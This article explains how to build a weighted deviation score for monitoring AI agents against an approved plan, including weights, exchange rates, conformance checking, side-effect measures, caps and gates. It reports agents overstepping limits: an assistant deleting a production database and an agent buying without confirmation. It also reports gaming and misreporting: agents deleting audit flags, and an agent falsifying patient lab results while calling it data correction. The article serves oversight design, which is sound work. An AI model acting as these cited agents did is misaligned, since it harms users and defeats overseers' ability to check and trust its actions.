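# Weighing compute, money, skipped steps and side effects in one deviation score

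## What a weighted-sum deviation score does

A weighted-sum deviation score is a single number that measures how far an AI agent has departed from a plan that someone approved before it started work. An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools, for example to query databases, run programs or make payments. It may use more computing time than the plan allowed, spend more money, leave out steps, or change things unrelated to the task. An evaluator measures each of these deviations, converts each measurement to a number between 0 and 1, multiplies it by a weight and adds up the results. A lower score is better. If the total exceeds a fixed budget, the agent must stop and ask for approval.

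The arithmetic is easy, but the weights are hard to choose because they set how much of one harm equals a given amount of another. For example, they determine how many wrongly altered customer records are as bad as one missed backup.

### The setting

The score requires a system in which one component proposes a plan, another approves it, and an agent carries it out. At checkpoints, a monitor stops the agent if it has departed too far from the plan. Drexler, at Oxford, calls a broader version of this arrangement an "open agency". In it, some models generate plans, others criticise them and help to choose between them, and task agents carry out the chosen actions in increments, under schedules and budgets.

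*Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026), a recent system from Princeton and the data company Snowflake, has a planner write its plan in a small programming language. An automated verifier checks the plan against the organisation's rules before the agent calls any tool. The agent can still depart from the plan, because the language model that executes it behaves partly at random, so a second check runs before every tool call and blocks any call that would break a rule. Departures that break no rule are still allowed, and somebody has to decide how much departure is too much.

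Zero deviation from a plan isn't always the right target. If a flight is cancelled or a service the agent needs starts refusing requests, the agent has to change the plan or give up on the goal. In *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon*, Tewari (2026) penalizes every action that a revision changes, because human overseers may have approved the old plan and other agents may be relying on it. A revision can still be worthwhile despite the penalty.

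Harmful deviations take many forms. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) describes a research system in which two agents got stuck in a loop of clarification requests for eleven days in late 2025, which cost $47,000. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes how Replit's coding assistant deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it, and how OpenAI's Operator agent made a purchase without the user's confirmation. A skipped step may leave no visible damage. In *AgentLTL*, Elkoussy and Perez (2026) give the example of a clinical triage agent that omits a required check for contraindications but still makes the right recommendation, and they count this as incorrect.

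An evaluator also cannot measure one of these quantities and infer the rest. Liu and Li (2026), in *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories*, record resources, money and risk separately for every event in a run. They point out that a wrong write or a deletion uses few tokens (the units of text by which providers bill for language models) but does disproportionate harm. The evaluator therefore has several numbers in different units, and the weighted sum is one way to combine them.

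### The formula

For n kinds of deviation, the score is

S = w₁v₁(x₁) + w₂v₂(x₂) + … + wₙvₙ(xₙ), where w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ = 1.

- S is the deviation score. It is 0 when the agent kept to the plan in every measured respect and 1 when every deviation is at its worst level.
- xᵢ is the raw amount of deviation i in its own unit, such as dollars or steps.
- vᵢ is the value function for deviation i, a curve that converts the raw amount into a number from 0 to 1. It runs over a range that the evaluator sets in advance, with 0 at the best level and 1 at the worst.
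- wᵢ is the weight of deviation i, the share of the total score that goes to moving that deviation across its whole range.

The simplest value function is a straight line. If the range starts at zero, vᵢ(xᵢ) is the raw amount divided by the top of the range.

The formula is much older than AI agents. Decision analysts call it the additive value model, and *Using the Swing Weight Matrix to Weight Multiple Objectives* (Parnell and Trainor, 2009) describes it as the most commonly used model in their field. The US Army, for example, used it to score about 100 installations for the 2005 round of base closures. A deviation score uses the same mathematics, except that a high score is bad rather than good.

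### The migration example

Suppose an agent is moving a customer database to a new server under an approved plan. The team that owns the database tracks four deviations: compute hours beyond the plan, dollars beyond the plan, steps the agent skipped, and records it changed outside the task. All four value functions are straight lines, and the budget is 0.20. The team set the weights, which we take as given for now.

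Runs P and Q both finished. Run P followed every step, but it used a lot of extra compute and changed ten records it should not have changed. Run Q used few resources but skipped two steps.

| Deviation | Range | Weight | Run P | Adds to P | Run Q | Adds to Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra compute | 0–100 hours | 0.05 | 80 hours | 0.040 | 10 hours | 0.005 |
| Extra money | $0–2,000 | 0.15 | $400 | 0.030 | $200 | 0.015 |
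| Skipped steps | 0–4 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0.150 |
| Records changed outside the task | 0–50 | 0.50 | 10 | 0.100 | 1 | 0.010 |
| Deviation score | | 1.00 | | 0.17 | | 0.18 |

The 80 extra hours in run P are 0.8 of the range, so that cell is 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04. Both runs stay within the budget, and P comes out ahead by 0.01, the amount a single changed record adds.

Many people would disagree that P is the better run, because it altered ten records while Q altered only one, and Q's skipping two steps may have done no harm. Others would worry more about the skipped steps, particularly if one of them was the backup. The weights, 0.30 for steps and 0.50 for records, don't do much to settle the disagreement, because nobody has direct intuitions about 0.30 of a score. It helps to convert the weights into something people do have views on.

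### From weights to exchange rates

With a straight-line value function, one more unit of a deviation always adds the same amount to the score, namely the weight divided by the length of the range. In the migration example:

- one compute hour adds 0.05 ÷ 100 = 0.0005
- one dollar adds 0.15 ÷ 2,000 = 0.000075
- one skipped step adds 0.30 ÷ 4 = 0.075
- one changed record adds 0.50 ÷ 50 = 0.01

Dividing one of these per-unit values by another gives an exchange rate, the amount of one harm that adds as much to the score as one unit of another. *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs* (Keeney, 2002) defines the same idea as the gain on one objective needed to make up for doing less well on another. A skipped step is equivalent to 0.075 ÷ 0.000075 = $1,000, or to 0.075 ÷ 0.01 = 7.5 changed records. A changed record is equivalent to about $133, and a compute hour to about $6.67.

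The team can now debate the trade-offs these weights imply. It can ask whether it would really pay $133 to keep one customer's record from being altered, and whether it agrees that eight altered records are slightly worse than one skipped step. Some implications are easy to miss in the weights themselves. One skipped step counts as much as 150 compute hours, which is more than the whole compute range, so no compute saving within that range can make up for a skipped step.

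These rates are constant only because the value functions are linear. In general, the exchange rate between two deviations is the ratio of their weights times the ratio of the slopes of their value functions at the current levels, and a curved function's slope changes with the level. Morton (2017), in *Multiattribute value elicitation*, gives the example of a house buyer for whom a price rise from £180,000 to £220,000 lowers value by 50 points, while a rise from £120,000 to £160,000 lowers it by only about 30. The value of a pound in points therefore depends on how much the buyer is already paying.

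A weighted sum assumes that the severity of one deviation does not depend on the others. In the migration example, a changed record adds 0.01 whether or not the agent also skipped the backup. But without a backup the team may be unable to restore the record, so the two deviations together could easily be worse than the sum of the two separately. Morton treats this kind of independence as a condition for using a weighted sum. Where it fails, the usual remedy is to redefine the measures or use a non-additive formula.

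### Why a weight means nothing without its range

The weights depend on the range over which each item is scored, so a weight of 0.50 for records does not mean that records are half of what matters, or that they are ten times as important as compute.

Suppose a colleague decides 50 changed records is far too many for a worst case and cuts the range to 0–20, leaving all the weights alone. Each record now adds 0.50 ÷ 20 = 0.025 to the score, so it counts as much as $333, up from $133. Run P now scores 0.32 and run Q 0.195. P was ahead before, but it is now behind Q and well over the budget, even though neither run has changed.

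To keep the old exchange rates, the colleague would have had to change the weights too. The new range for records is two-fifths of the old one, so their weight should drop from 0.50 to 0.20. The four weights then add up to 0.70, and dividing each by 0.70 restores a total of 1, with roughly 0.07 for compute, 0.21 for money, 0.43 for steps and 0.29 for records. The budget must also be divided by 0.70, which makes it about 0.29. P and Q then stand exactly where they did before, relative to each other and to the budget. Parnell and Trainor state the general rule that when one range narrows and the others stay constant, that measure's weight must fall and the other weights must rise.

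This is why decision analysts criticize the question "how important is this?" Parnell and Trainor call it inadequately defined and say that importance weights have no mathematical definition without a range. Morton gives the example of asking whether saving money or saving lives is more important, which can't be answered as it stands. It is possible to answer how much to pay for a safety feature that saves a given number of lives on average, even if people disagree about the amount.

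People rate an attribute's importance without taking its range into account. In two experiments, *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (1995) compared ways of obtaining weights and found that direct importance ratings did not change with the range at all, although in theory a wider range calls for a larger weight. A team that bases its weights on such ratings and later changes a range will therefore change its exchange rates without noticing.

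### Exchange rates that nobody chose

Equal weights still put a dollar value on customer records, so a designer can't avoid that comparison by setting all four weights to 0.25. With the original ranges, those weights make a skipped step worth $500, a compute hour $20 and a changed record $40, which is less than a third of the record's previous value. Run P scores 0.30 and has to stop, while run Q still scores 0.18. Leaving a deviation out of the sum values it at $0.

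The best-known case of this is the United Nations' Human Development Index, which combines income, schooling and life expectancy in one number for each country. Ravallion, in *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index*, observes that combining income and life expectancy implicitly puts a money value on an extra year of life. That value is the extra income that would keep the index constant if people lived a year less. The reports that publish the index had never explicitly discussed it. Decancq and Lugo, in *Weights in Multidimensional Indices of Well-Being*, conclude that those who set weights should make them explicit, so that the public can scrutinise them, and should choose them with the resulting trade-offs in mind.

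An agent's overseer can do the same check in a few minutes by dividing each weight by the range of its measure, picking a familiar unit such as the dollar, and writing out how much one unit of every other measure is worth in it. If any of these values looks indefensible, the weights are wrong, even if they looked reasonable as percentages.

### Why people want one number anyway

Given all this, keeping four separate figures might seem wiser. The case for adding them up is mostly practical.

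A combined score needs only one limit, which the agent can divide among the kinds of deviation as the task requires. A limit of 0.20 allows 20 changed records and nothing else, or two skipped steps and five changed records, or the full range of extra compute and money together. With separate limits, whoever sets them would have to predict which kind of trouble a migration will run into.

A single number also gives a ranking. *AgentAudit* (Nag, Sachita and colleagues, 2026) rates agents on ten components and combines the ratings in a weighted sum because comparing ten scores across many agents is difficult. A sum also works as a running total. With straight-line value functions, every event adds a known amount, so a monitor can update the score at each checkpoint and see how much of the limit remains. Run P ended 0.03 below the limit, which left room for three more records but not for a skipped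 step.

Published agent systems differ on whether to combine measures into one score. Elkoussy and Perez add up weighted rule violations, and Nag and colleagues add up component scores. Ye and Tan instead end a run as soon as any one resource is used up, and *Concordat* (2026) does the same with tokens, tool calls and dollars. Rabanser and colleagues average most of their reliability measures but keep safety out of the average. Bhati (2026), in *Beyond Code Generation*, calls for a weighted objective inside mandatory limits and describes the weights as "organizational policy, not universal constants".

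A single score doesn't have to be a sum. For monitoring, Ye and Tan report the share used of whichever limit is closest to running out. If the four ranges in the migration example were limits, run P would score 80 per cent, because of its compute hours, and run Q would score 50 per cent, because of its skipped steps. Q would then rank ahead of P, the reverse of the weighted sum's order.

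## Measuring each kind of deviation before weighing it

The comparison of runs P and Q took 80 hours, $400, two skipped steps and ten records as given. Each of these raw amounts depends on a counting rule, and a different rule can change an exchange rate as much as a different weight would.

### Compute and money

An agent that uses less compute or money than the plan allowed has a deviation of zero, not a negative one.

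Tokens are the obvious unit for a language model's compute, but they are a poor measure of spending because their prices vary widely. On OpenAI's *Flagship models* price list, a million tokens on a GPT-6 model for security work cost $20 as fresh input and $2 as input cached from an earlier request. Writing input to the cache costs $25 or $50, depending on how long it stays there, and output costs $100. Web searches cost extra. Hidden reasoning counts as output, so a user pays for about 3,300 output tokens when a model reasons for 3,000 tokens and gives a 300-token answer, according to *How are reasoning tokens, cached tokens, input tokens, and output tokens counted*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum.

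Caching makes the biggest difference, because an agent sends the history of its work back to the model with every request. In *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026), one coding agent took in 15.31 billion input tokens, 99.3% of them from the cache. This cut the cost by 88.6%, so multiplying the token count by the normal input price would have overstated the cost almost ninefold. Even cheap tokens can make up a large share of the cost when there are enough of them. *TraceLab* (2026) attributes 59.5% of the cost of coding sessions to re-reading old context and only 11.2% to output.

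A run can also look cheap because another run has just loaded the same files into the cache. Eight runs shared each server in *Context Has a Price* (2026), so the paper treats a token as cached only if the run's own previous request could have supplied it. That rule is fairer for comparing agents, while the invoice is the right figure for a budget in real dollars. Either way, the team should keep the token counts by type because, as Liu and Li point out, the same usage costs different amounts under different model versions, pricing dates and billing rules.

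Failed runs and retries cost money, whether or not the retries work. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models four times on each of 500 software problems. On the same problem, a model's most expensive run cost about twice as much as its cheapest. The expensive runs were not reliably more accurate, and they involved a lot of repeated viewing and editing of the same files.

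An agent that spends double the planned amount may just have been unlucky. It makes sense to base the allowance on several past runs of similar tasks rather than on the agent's own forecast, because all eight models underestimated their token use, and the correlation between forecast and actual use was 0.39 at best.

### Skipped steps

A good result doesn't show that the agent followed the plan. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) examined 58 runs in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet got a perfect outcome score, and found that it broke at least one procedural rule in 48 of them. In *BABA-Bench* (2026), which tests agents that act on behalf of patients, agents broke a rule in 254 of the 921 runs that reached every required outcome. The evaluator has to compare the log of the agent's actions with the plan.

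Conformance checking is a standard method for measuring deviations from a plan in process mining, a field that studies business processes through the event logs of company software. *A Task Taxonomy for Conformance Checking* (Rehse, Grohs and colleagues, 2025) describes alignment as the method's most advanced form. An algorithm lines up the log with a sequence of steps that the plan allows. A step that appears in both is a match. A step in the log with no partner in the plan is "inserted", and a planned step with no partner in the log is "missing". Each inserted or missing step has a penalty, and the algorithm looks for the line-up with the lowest total.

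Suppose the migration plan had five steps: back up the database, copy the records, check the copy, switch customers to the new server, and notify the team. Run Q's log also has five entries: copy, copy again after a timeout, switch, check, notify. With a cost of 1 for every mismatch, one of the cheapest line-ups is:

| Plan | Back up | Copy | – | Check | Switch | – | Notify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
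| Log | – | Copy | Copy | – | Switch | Check | Notify |
| Cost | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The total is 4. The worst line-up would match nothing and total 10, for five missing and five inserted steps. Rehse and colleagues define "fitness", the usual summary figure, as 1 minus the actual total divided by the worst total, here 1 − 4/10 = 0.6. The two missing steps are the ones that run Q skipped. The agent checked the copy, but only after customers were already using it.

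The common default is to give every deviation a weight of 1. *Conformance Checking of Mixed-paradigm Process Models* (2020) states this explicitly, and *A Privacy-Preserving Approach to Conformance Checking* (2026) minimises the number of mismatches, which is equivalent. Equal weights still imply a judgement about severity, since they treat one missing backup as being as bad as one repeated copy command, which few database teams would accept.

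Other penalties are possible. Rafiei, Pourbafrani and van der Aalst (2025), in *Federated Conformance Checking*, note that the penalty can depend on the activity, since skipping a payment may be worse than sending too many letters. When Elkoussy and Perez compare an agent's tool calls with a reference sequence, they assign a penalty of 0.5 for the right tool with the wrong arguments and 1 for any other mismatch. Under the scoring guide in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026), extra actions and retries carry no penalty unless they displace a planned step, so run Q's second copy command would not be penalized.

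Unequal penalties can backfire, because the algorithm always returns the line-up with the lowest total. Say the penalty is 5 for a missing backup, 3 for a missing check, 2 for a missing switch and 0.5 for any inserted step. The line-up in the table now totals 5 + 0.5 + 3 + 0.5 = 9. But the algorithm can also match the check and treat the switch as the step that is out of place. That totals 5 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 2 = 8, so the algorithm will return that line-up instead. Even if the team raised the penalty for a missing check to 100, run Q would still score 8. If the team is worried about switching before checking, it should write a separate rule for that and test the log against it.

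A step can also be wrong to different degrees. Zhang, Genga and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Multi-perspective conformance checking with fuzzy sets*, describe a loan process in which only applications for at least €10,000 should get a fraud check. Ordinary conformance checking treats an unnecessary check on a €9,950 loan the same as one on a €2,000 loan. Zhang and colleagues replaced the fixed penalty with one that is 0 at €10,000 and rises to 1 as the loan amount falls to €3,050. An unnecessary check then gets a penalty of about 0.007 on the €9,950 loan and 1 on the €2,000 loan.

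Zhang and colleagues tested the sliding penalty on 5,000 synthetic cases, and fitness rose for 24.3% of them. It also resolved some ambiguous diagnoses. Under the fixed penalty, 744 unnecessary fraud checks had two explanations tied for the lowest penalty, but only 177 did under the sliding one. However, they set the limits of tolerance by how often each value occurred in the data, and a frequent violation can still be serious. They also graded only data values, reasoning that an agent or employee usually either performs a step or skips it.

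### Side effects

The simplest way to measure side effects is to count the changes outside the task. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) applies this method to 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks. Each task comes with a list of the changes the user authorised, and a program checks the agent's log for any others. Of 2,211 runs by eleven models, 15.2% contained an unauthorised change, as did 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal. Much of this came from ambiguous requests, where the agent guessed instead of asking. On the unambiguous tasks, 4.1% of successful runs contained an unauthorised change.

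Counting unauthorized changes is easy and repeatable, but it measures whether the agent stayed within its permission, not how much harm it did. The count also depends on the unit. If an agent cancels a weekly meeting for the rest of the year, the team could count one command or several dozen cancelled meetings.

Grading changes by how easily someone can undo them comes closer to measuring harm. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts agent actions into five classes: no effect, restorable, compensable, hard to recover and irreversible. A change counts as restorable only if someone saved the previous state, the agent can write it back without help, and nobody outside has seen the change or acted on it. *Revisable by Design* (2026) uses four similar classes and traces them to database research from the 1980s.

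These grades involve a lot of judgement. When Sufi reviewed 148 of the ratings with AI help, 75 matched the draft and 67 came out as harder to undo than in the draft. Undoing a change can also do damage. In Waghmare and Sufi's file tests, restoring a saved copy always erased any later edits by a colleague. Merging the versions preserved those edits if they were in a different paragraph, but if both people had edited the same line, the software could not resolve the conflict.

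The classes are also only ranks. They don't show how much worse an irreversible change is than a restorable one, so the team has to assign numbers before it can add them up. *POLAR* (2026) gives each action a reversibility value between 0 and 1, lowers it when a remedy would recover only part of the loss, and sets it to 0 for irreversible actions. The team could instead price the loss that would remain after the best available repair.

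A more general approach is to measure lost options. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) develops one such measure as a penalty for training agents. The measure compares how easily the agent can reach each possible state now with how easily it could have reached that state from a baseline, and averages the losses. Some earlier methods measured only whether the agent could return to the baseline, so the penalty for breaking one vase was the same as for breaking a hundred.

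Relative reachability does distinguish the two, but it oddly counts each additional broken vase less than the one before. Three vases, each intact or broken, have eight possible states. While all are intact, the agent can reach all eight. Breaking one vase rules out four of them, breaking two rules out six, and breaking all three rules out seven. If all states count equally and the time needed to reach them doesn't matter, the losses are 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875. The first broken vase therefore adds four times as much to the loss as the third.

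The baseline also matters, because measuring from the state at the start of the task penalises the agent for changes other people make. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' simulations, this led the agent to take sushi off a conveyor belt so that a customer couldn't eat it. They preferred to compare each action with doing nothing at that moment. For an agent with an approved plan, the natural baseline is the state the plan would have produced, because someone has already accepted the plan's changes.

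*You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) measures harm by replaying a fixed set of later events on the state the agent left behind and taking the share that fail. This is a practical substitute for listing every possible state of a customer database, which nobody can do. The migration team could replay 50 ordinary customer requests on the new server. If four failed, the harm would be 0.08. The replay would catch damage that a count of changed records misses, such as a single altered setting that stops everyone from logging in.

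### Straight and curved value functions

Once the team has a raw amount, it has to choose the shape of the value function. A straight line is right if every additional unit does the same harm, but often the harm per unit changes. Staff may be able to fix a few wrong records by hand but have to take the service offline for 40, so the curve should get steeper. In other cases, the first wrong record may mean that nobody can trust the data and someone has to audit the whole table. Most of the harm then comes at the start, so the curve should flatten.

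The choice determines whether ten small harms equal one large one. With x changed records and a range of 0–50:

| Value function | One record | Ten records in one run | Ten runs with one record each, added up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight: x/50 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Steepening: (x/50)² | 0.0004 | 0.04 | 0.004 |
| Flattening: √(x/50) | 0.14 | 0.45 | 1.41 |

Ten incidents of one record and one incident of ten records get the same total score only with the straight line. With the steepening curve, the single large incident is ten times as bad as the ten small ones combined. With the flattening curve, the small ones together are about three times as bad as the large one. During a run, the monitor has to apply a curved function to the running total at each checkpoint. If it scored each checkpoint separately and added the results, an agent that changed ten records one at a time would get 0.004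 under the steepening curve when it should get 0.04.

Every value function also stops at 1, so harm beyond the worst level in its range doesn't raise the score. With a range of 0–50, an agent that changes 5,000 records gets the same score as one that changes 50. The team should therefore set the worst level at a point it doesn't expect any run to exceed, and a separate limit can cover anything beyond it.

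A curve can't account for harms that differ in kind, because its only input is the number of changes. It counts a deleted account as one change, the same as an altered phone number. The team can track deletions as a separate deviation, or count each deletion as, say, ten alterations. The second option sets another exchange rate, which needs as much thought as the weights.

### When it is valid to add deviations

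A weighted sum assumes mutual preferential independence, which means that for any group of deviations, a person's ranking of combinations within the group doesn't depend on the levels of the deviations outside it. When we compare two combinations with the other deviations held fixed, the terms for those deviations are the same on both sides and cancel out, so the sum can't represent a preference that depends on them. Kujawski (2003), in *Multi-criteria decision analysis*, advises analysts to check whether independence is a reasonable assumption in each problem.

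Anyone can run a simple version of the check:

1. Write down two outcomes that trade one deviation against another, such as one wrongly changed record against $100 of extra spending.
2. Assume that everything else went to plan, and decide which outcome is worse.
3. Assume that something else went wrong, equally in both outcomes, and decide again.
4. If the answer has changed, a weighted sum of these deviations will misjudge some runs.

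Passing once proves little, so the team should repeat this with several amounts and with each of the other deviations.

In the migration example, suppose restoring a wrong record from the backup costs $20. If the agent skipped the backup, someone has to reconstruct the record from old emails and invoices, which costs $500. One wrong record is therefore better than $100 of extra spending if there is a backup, but worse if there isn't. The test fails because the answer depends on whether the agent skipped the backup.

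| Wrong records | Repair cost with backup | Repair cost without backup | Extra cost of having skipped the backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| 1 | $20 | $500 | $480 |
| 10 | $200 | $5,000 | $4,800 |

The figures in the last column differ between rows, so the costs are not additive, and neither a wrong record nor a skipped backup has a fixed cost. Run P changed ten records and had a backup, so the repair costs $200. Run Q changed one record without a backup, and the repair costs $500. But the original score's penalty for changed records was ten times as large for P as for Q. If repair is the only harm, the $133 per record that the weights imply is too high for P and too low for Q.

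Some schemes for classifying agent actions already make reversibility depend on whether the system has a saved copy. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) calls a change reversible only if the system holds a recent snapshot of the object and can restore it without outside help. In Waghmare and Sufi's scheme, a saved copy can move an edit to the restorable class, but the edit returns to its original class if the system fails to save one.

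Redefining the deviations is usually the better fix. The team can split "records changed" into records changed with a backup, at $20 each, and records changed without one, at $500 each. Run P changed ten records with a backup, and run Q changed one without. With this split, the team can add the costs again.

The alternative is an interaction term, an extra term that depends on two deviations at once. If r is the number of wrong records and b is 1 when the agent skipped the backup and 0 otherwise, the repair cost is

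20r + 480rb dollars.

This gives the right answer in every row of the table, but how much a record counts now depends on b, so the team can no longer write down a single exchange rate for it. Four deviations also form six possible pairs, and someone has to justify a number for each pair that interacts. The team also has to rescale the total to keep the worst possible score at 1.

### Counting one harm twice

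Both repairs create a risk of double counting. If the price of a wrong record already includes the $480 for the missing backup, the team shouldn't charge for that $480 again by listing the backup as a skipped step, which would add another $1,000 under the original weights. Skipping the backup may do a separate harm, because a crash could have destroyed the whole database for several hours afterward. The team can charge for that risk too, but as a separate figure that excludes the cost of repairing records.

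Compute and money overlap in the same way. Suppose the $400 in run P was the bill for its 80 extra hours, at $5 an hour. The score then counts those hours twice, once as compute and once as dollars, so each hour weighs as much as $11.67 of spending instead of the $6.67 that the weights imply. The team should either leave compute out of the dollar figure or stop counting the hours separately.

Lists of rules are especially prone to counting one mistake more than once. Elkoussy and Perez warn that if every rule has the same weight, one early arithmetic error can cause all the later checks that depend on the result to fail, so they give those checks less weight. Some overlap remained in their tests. An agent that called tools in the wrong order tended to break both the rule on the overall sequence and the rules on pairs of calls, and the pair rules accounted for 55–77% of the points that models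 lost. In run Q, the alignment counted the late check as both a missing step and an inserted one, and the repeated copy command would count toward both spending and inserted steps.

To find such overlaps, the team can go through a log and note every deviation that each event increases. If an event increases more than one, the team should ask whether it would still object to one of them if the other had not occurred. For example, an unapproved purchase spends money and skips an approval. Most teams would object to the skipped approval even if the item had been free, so it is reasonable to count both in the score.

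## Deciding which harms may be traded and which need a separate limit

With a single budget, the agent can choose which harms it does. In the migration example, an agent that skips no steps and uses no extra money or compute can alter 20 customers' records and stay within the budget of 0.20. This is called compensation, because good results on steps, money and compute offset a bad result on records. The team may never have decided that 20 altered records were acceptable.

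If the team wants the agent to stop after changing five records, raising the weight on records isn't enough. Even if records had the entire weight of 1, each change would add only 1 ÷ 50 = 0.02, and the agent could still change ten. Cutting the budget to 0.05 would stop it at five under the original weights, but then a single skipped step, which adds 0.075, would also exceed the budget.

Developers of neural networks have the same problem when they add a requirement, such as a fairness limit, to the training objective as a penalty with a fixed coefficient. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) point out in *Position* that the coefficient sets a trade-off rather than a level, so developers need trial and error to find one that meets the requirement. The penalty also allows training to trade a hard requirement against performance. They recommend imposing non-negotiable requirements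 as constraints.

### Harms that should leave the sum

Giving a harm a weight implies that the approver would accept it for a large enough benefit. The team can check this before the run by asking whether the approver would allow one wrongly altered record to save $100, $10,000 or $1 million. If some amount would be enough, the harm belongs in the sum, though perhaps with a much larger weight. If no amount would be enough, the harm needs a gate, a separate pass-or-fail limit that no good result elsewhere can offset. Extreme cases are worth testing because "never" is often just a first reaction. An approver who rules out any altered record might still accept one misspelt street name to avoid a month without service.

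Irreversibility is one reason for a gate. Savings can offset damage when someone could use them to repair it, and $133 may well pay an employee to correct a phone number. But no amount of savings can restore a customer's order history if the agent deleted the only copy. Irreversibility alone isn't enough, though, because an agent can't unsend a routine notification either, and a team that gated every irreversible action would have to approve every routine email. The gate should cover losses that are both permanent and large, while a separate budget can limit the smaller ones.

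Legal duties are another reason for a separate limit, because an approver has no authority to waive the law. However, some duties have a trade-off built in. British law asks employers to reduce many risks as far as is "reasonably practicable". The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, quotes a judgment that explains the phrase. Under that judgment, the owner must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble of averting it, and may leave out a precaution only if that burden is in "gross disproportion" to the risk. A duty of this kind should be scored with an exchange rate that strongly favours safety rather than given a separate limit.

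Consent matters because the people who gain from a trade are often not the people who lose. If the agent saves money by taking risks with customer data, the team keeps the savings and the customers bear the loss. Still, the team can't set a gate wherever consent is missing, because almost any migration exposes customers to some risk they haven't agreed to. Anthropic's published principles for its Claude models list consent among the factors that affect how much weight a harm deserves, along with reversibility and the number of people affected. For the migration team, that would mean giving small harms to customers more weight in the score and setting a gate for severe ones.

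A separate limit is most clearly justified when the agent could damage the team's ability to check it, because the whole score is calculated from records of what the agent did. An agent that deletes log entries lowers its own deviation score. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models on 40 tasks in which a performance target conflicted with a legal, ethical or safety rule. Some agents deleted audit flags. The share of runs with a deliberate violation ranged from 0% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.8% for Grok 4.20, and was at least 25% for most models.

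In one task, the agent had to invite at least 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial, but only 30 qualified. It overwrote the lab results of the other 25 so that they passed the screening, and described this as correcting data errors. Falsifying 20 records would have met the target, and that many fit within the budget under the migration team's weights.

### Six designs applied to the same two runs

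Suppose the team decides that the agent must never switch customers to the new server without a backup. The agent followed this rule in run P and broke it in run Q. The table shows the results of applying six designs to the two runs, with all other figures as before.

| Design | Rule | Run P | Run Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | Stop above 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| Sum with a cap | After a breach, the score is at least 0.70 | 0.17 | 0.70 |
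| Multiplying penalty | Multiply (1 − score) by (1 − share of actions in breach)², then subtract the result from 1 | 0.17 | 0.48 |
| Gate | Any breach stops the run, whatever the score | 0.17 | Stopped |
| Strict priority order | Compare skipped steps first, then records, dollars and hours | First | Second |
| Separate budgets | At most 40 hours, $300, one step and eight records | Stopped | Stopped |

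A cap limits how good the total score can be after a serious failure. In a deviation score, where lower is better, the cap becomes a minimum. AgentAudit, in which 100 is the best score, has such a cap. Nag and colleagues gave its largest weights, 0.15 each, to whether the user's instruction reached the model intact and whether the tools returned correct results, because a failure in either invalidates everything that follows. Planning, tool selection, tool invocation and alignment have weights of 0.10 each. Memory, security and faithfulness to the tools' output have 0.08 each. "Execution integrity", or whether the agent kept to the expected course of action, has only 0.06 because they consider drifting from that course a sign of poor quality but not necessarily an error. Nag and colleagues chose these weights by argument and say they still need to calibrate them empirically.

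With those weights, an agent that scored 0 on security and 100 on everything else would get 92. AgentAudit therefore caps the total at 30 if security, faithfulness or execution integrity scores 29.9 or below. Execution integrity can trigger the cap even though it has the smallest weight. A team can therefore treat a harm as minor in ordinary amounts and still cap the score when the harm is extreme.

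The cap makes the total drop sharply when the faithfulness score falls just below 30. If an agent scores 100 on the other nine components, a faithfulness score of 30 gives a total of 94.4, while 29.9 gives 30. AgentAudit uses a language model to judge part of this component, and the published results come from one run per task, so a slight misjudgement could lower an agent's total by 64 points.

Averaging the totals across tasks also lets high scores compensate for critical failures again. GPT-5 hit the cap for critical failures on two of nine tasks, one with malicious instructions hidden in an email and one with an attempt to talk the model out of its safety rules. It averaged 95 on the other seven, so its overall mean was still 80.6. Anyone who reports such an average should also give the number of critical failures.

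A multiplying penalty lowers the score gradually, with no threshold at which it suddenly drops. *GroundEval* (Flynt, 2026) tests whether agents answer questions using only evidence they had permission to see. It computes a weighted sum of two scores, one for the answer and one for how the agent searched, and multiplies it by (1 − v)², where v is the rate of violations across all the agent's tool calls. A violation rate of 25% leaves 56% of the score, and a rate of 50% leaves 25%. On questions about what a particular employee could have known, DeepSeek-V4-Pro had a violation rate of 12.4%, which reduced its score from 0.468 to 0.359.

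Flynt describes this factor as a gate, but agents can still trade violations for good answers. An otherwise perfect agent with a 5% violation rate scores 0.90 and beats a fully compliant agent that scores 0.85. Using a rate also dilutes serious breaches. One of the five actions in Run Q was a breach, so its penalty factor is 0.64 and its deviation score rises from 0.18 to 0.48. If the agent had taken 100 actions with the same breach, the factor would be 0.98 and the deviation score just under 0.20, within the budget. Running 95 more harmless queries doesn't make it any less dangerous to switch customers over without a backup, so a team that uses this design should base the penalty on the number and severity of breaches.

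A strict priority order, whether used to rank finished runs or to train an agent, compares runs on the most important deviation first and on the next one only if they tie. Run P ranks first because it skipped no steps, and it would still rank first if it had altered 5,000 records. Money and compute would hardly ever matter, because longer runs rarely tie exactly on both skipped steps and altered records. Anthropic's principles list priorities in order, with safety first and helpfulness last, but Claude is meant to weigh them in an overall judgement in which the higher ones usually prevail.

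Separate budgets prevent all trading between deviations. In Agent Contracts, Ye and Tan set a separate limit on each of tokens, tool calls, searches, seconds and dollars. But they define success as a weighted sum of conditions reaching a threshold, so a run can fail one condition and still count as fulfilled.

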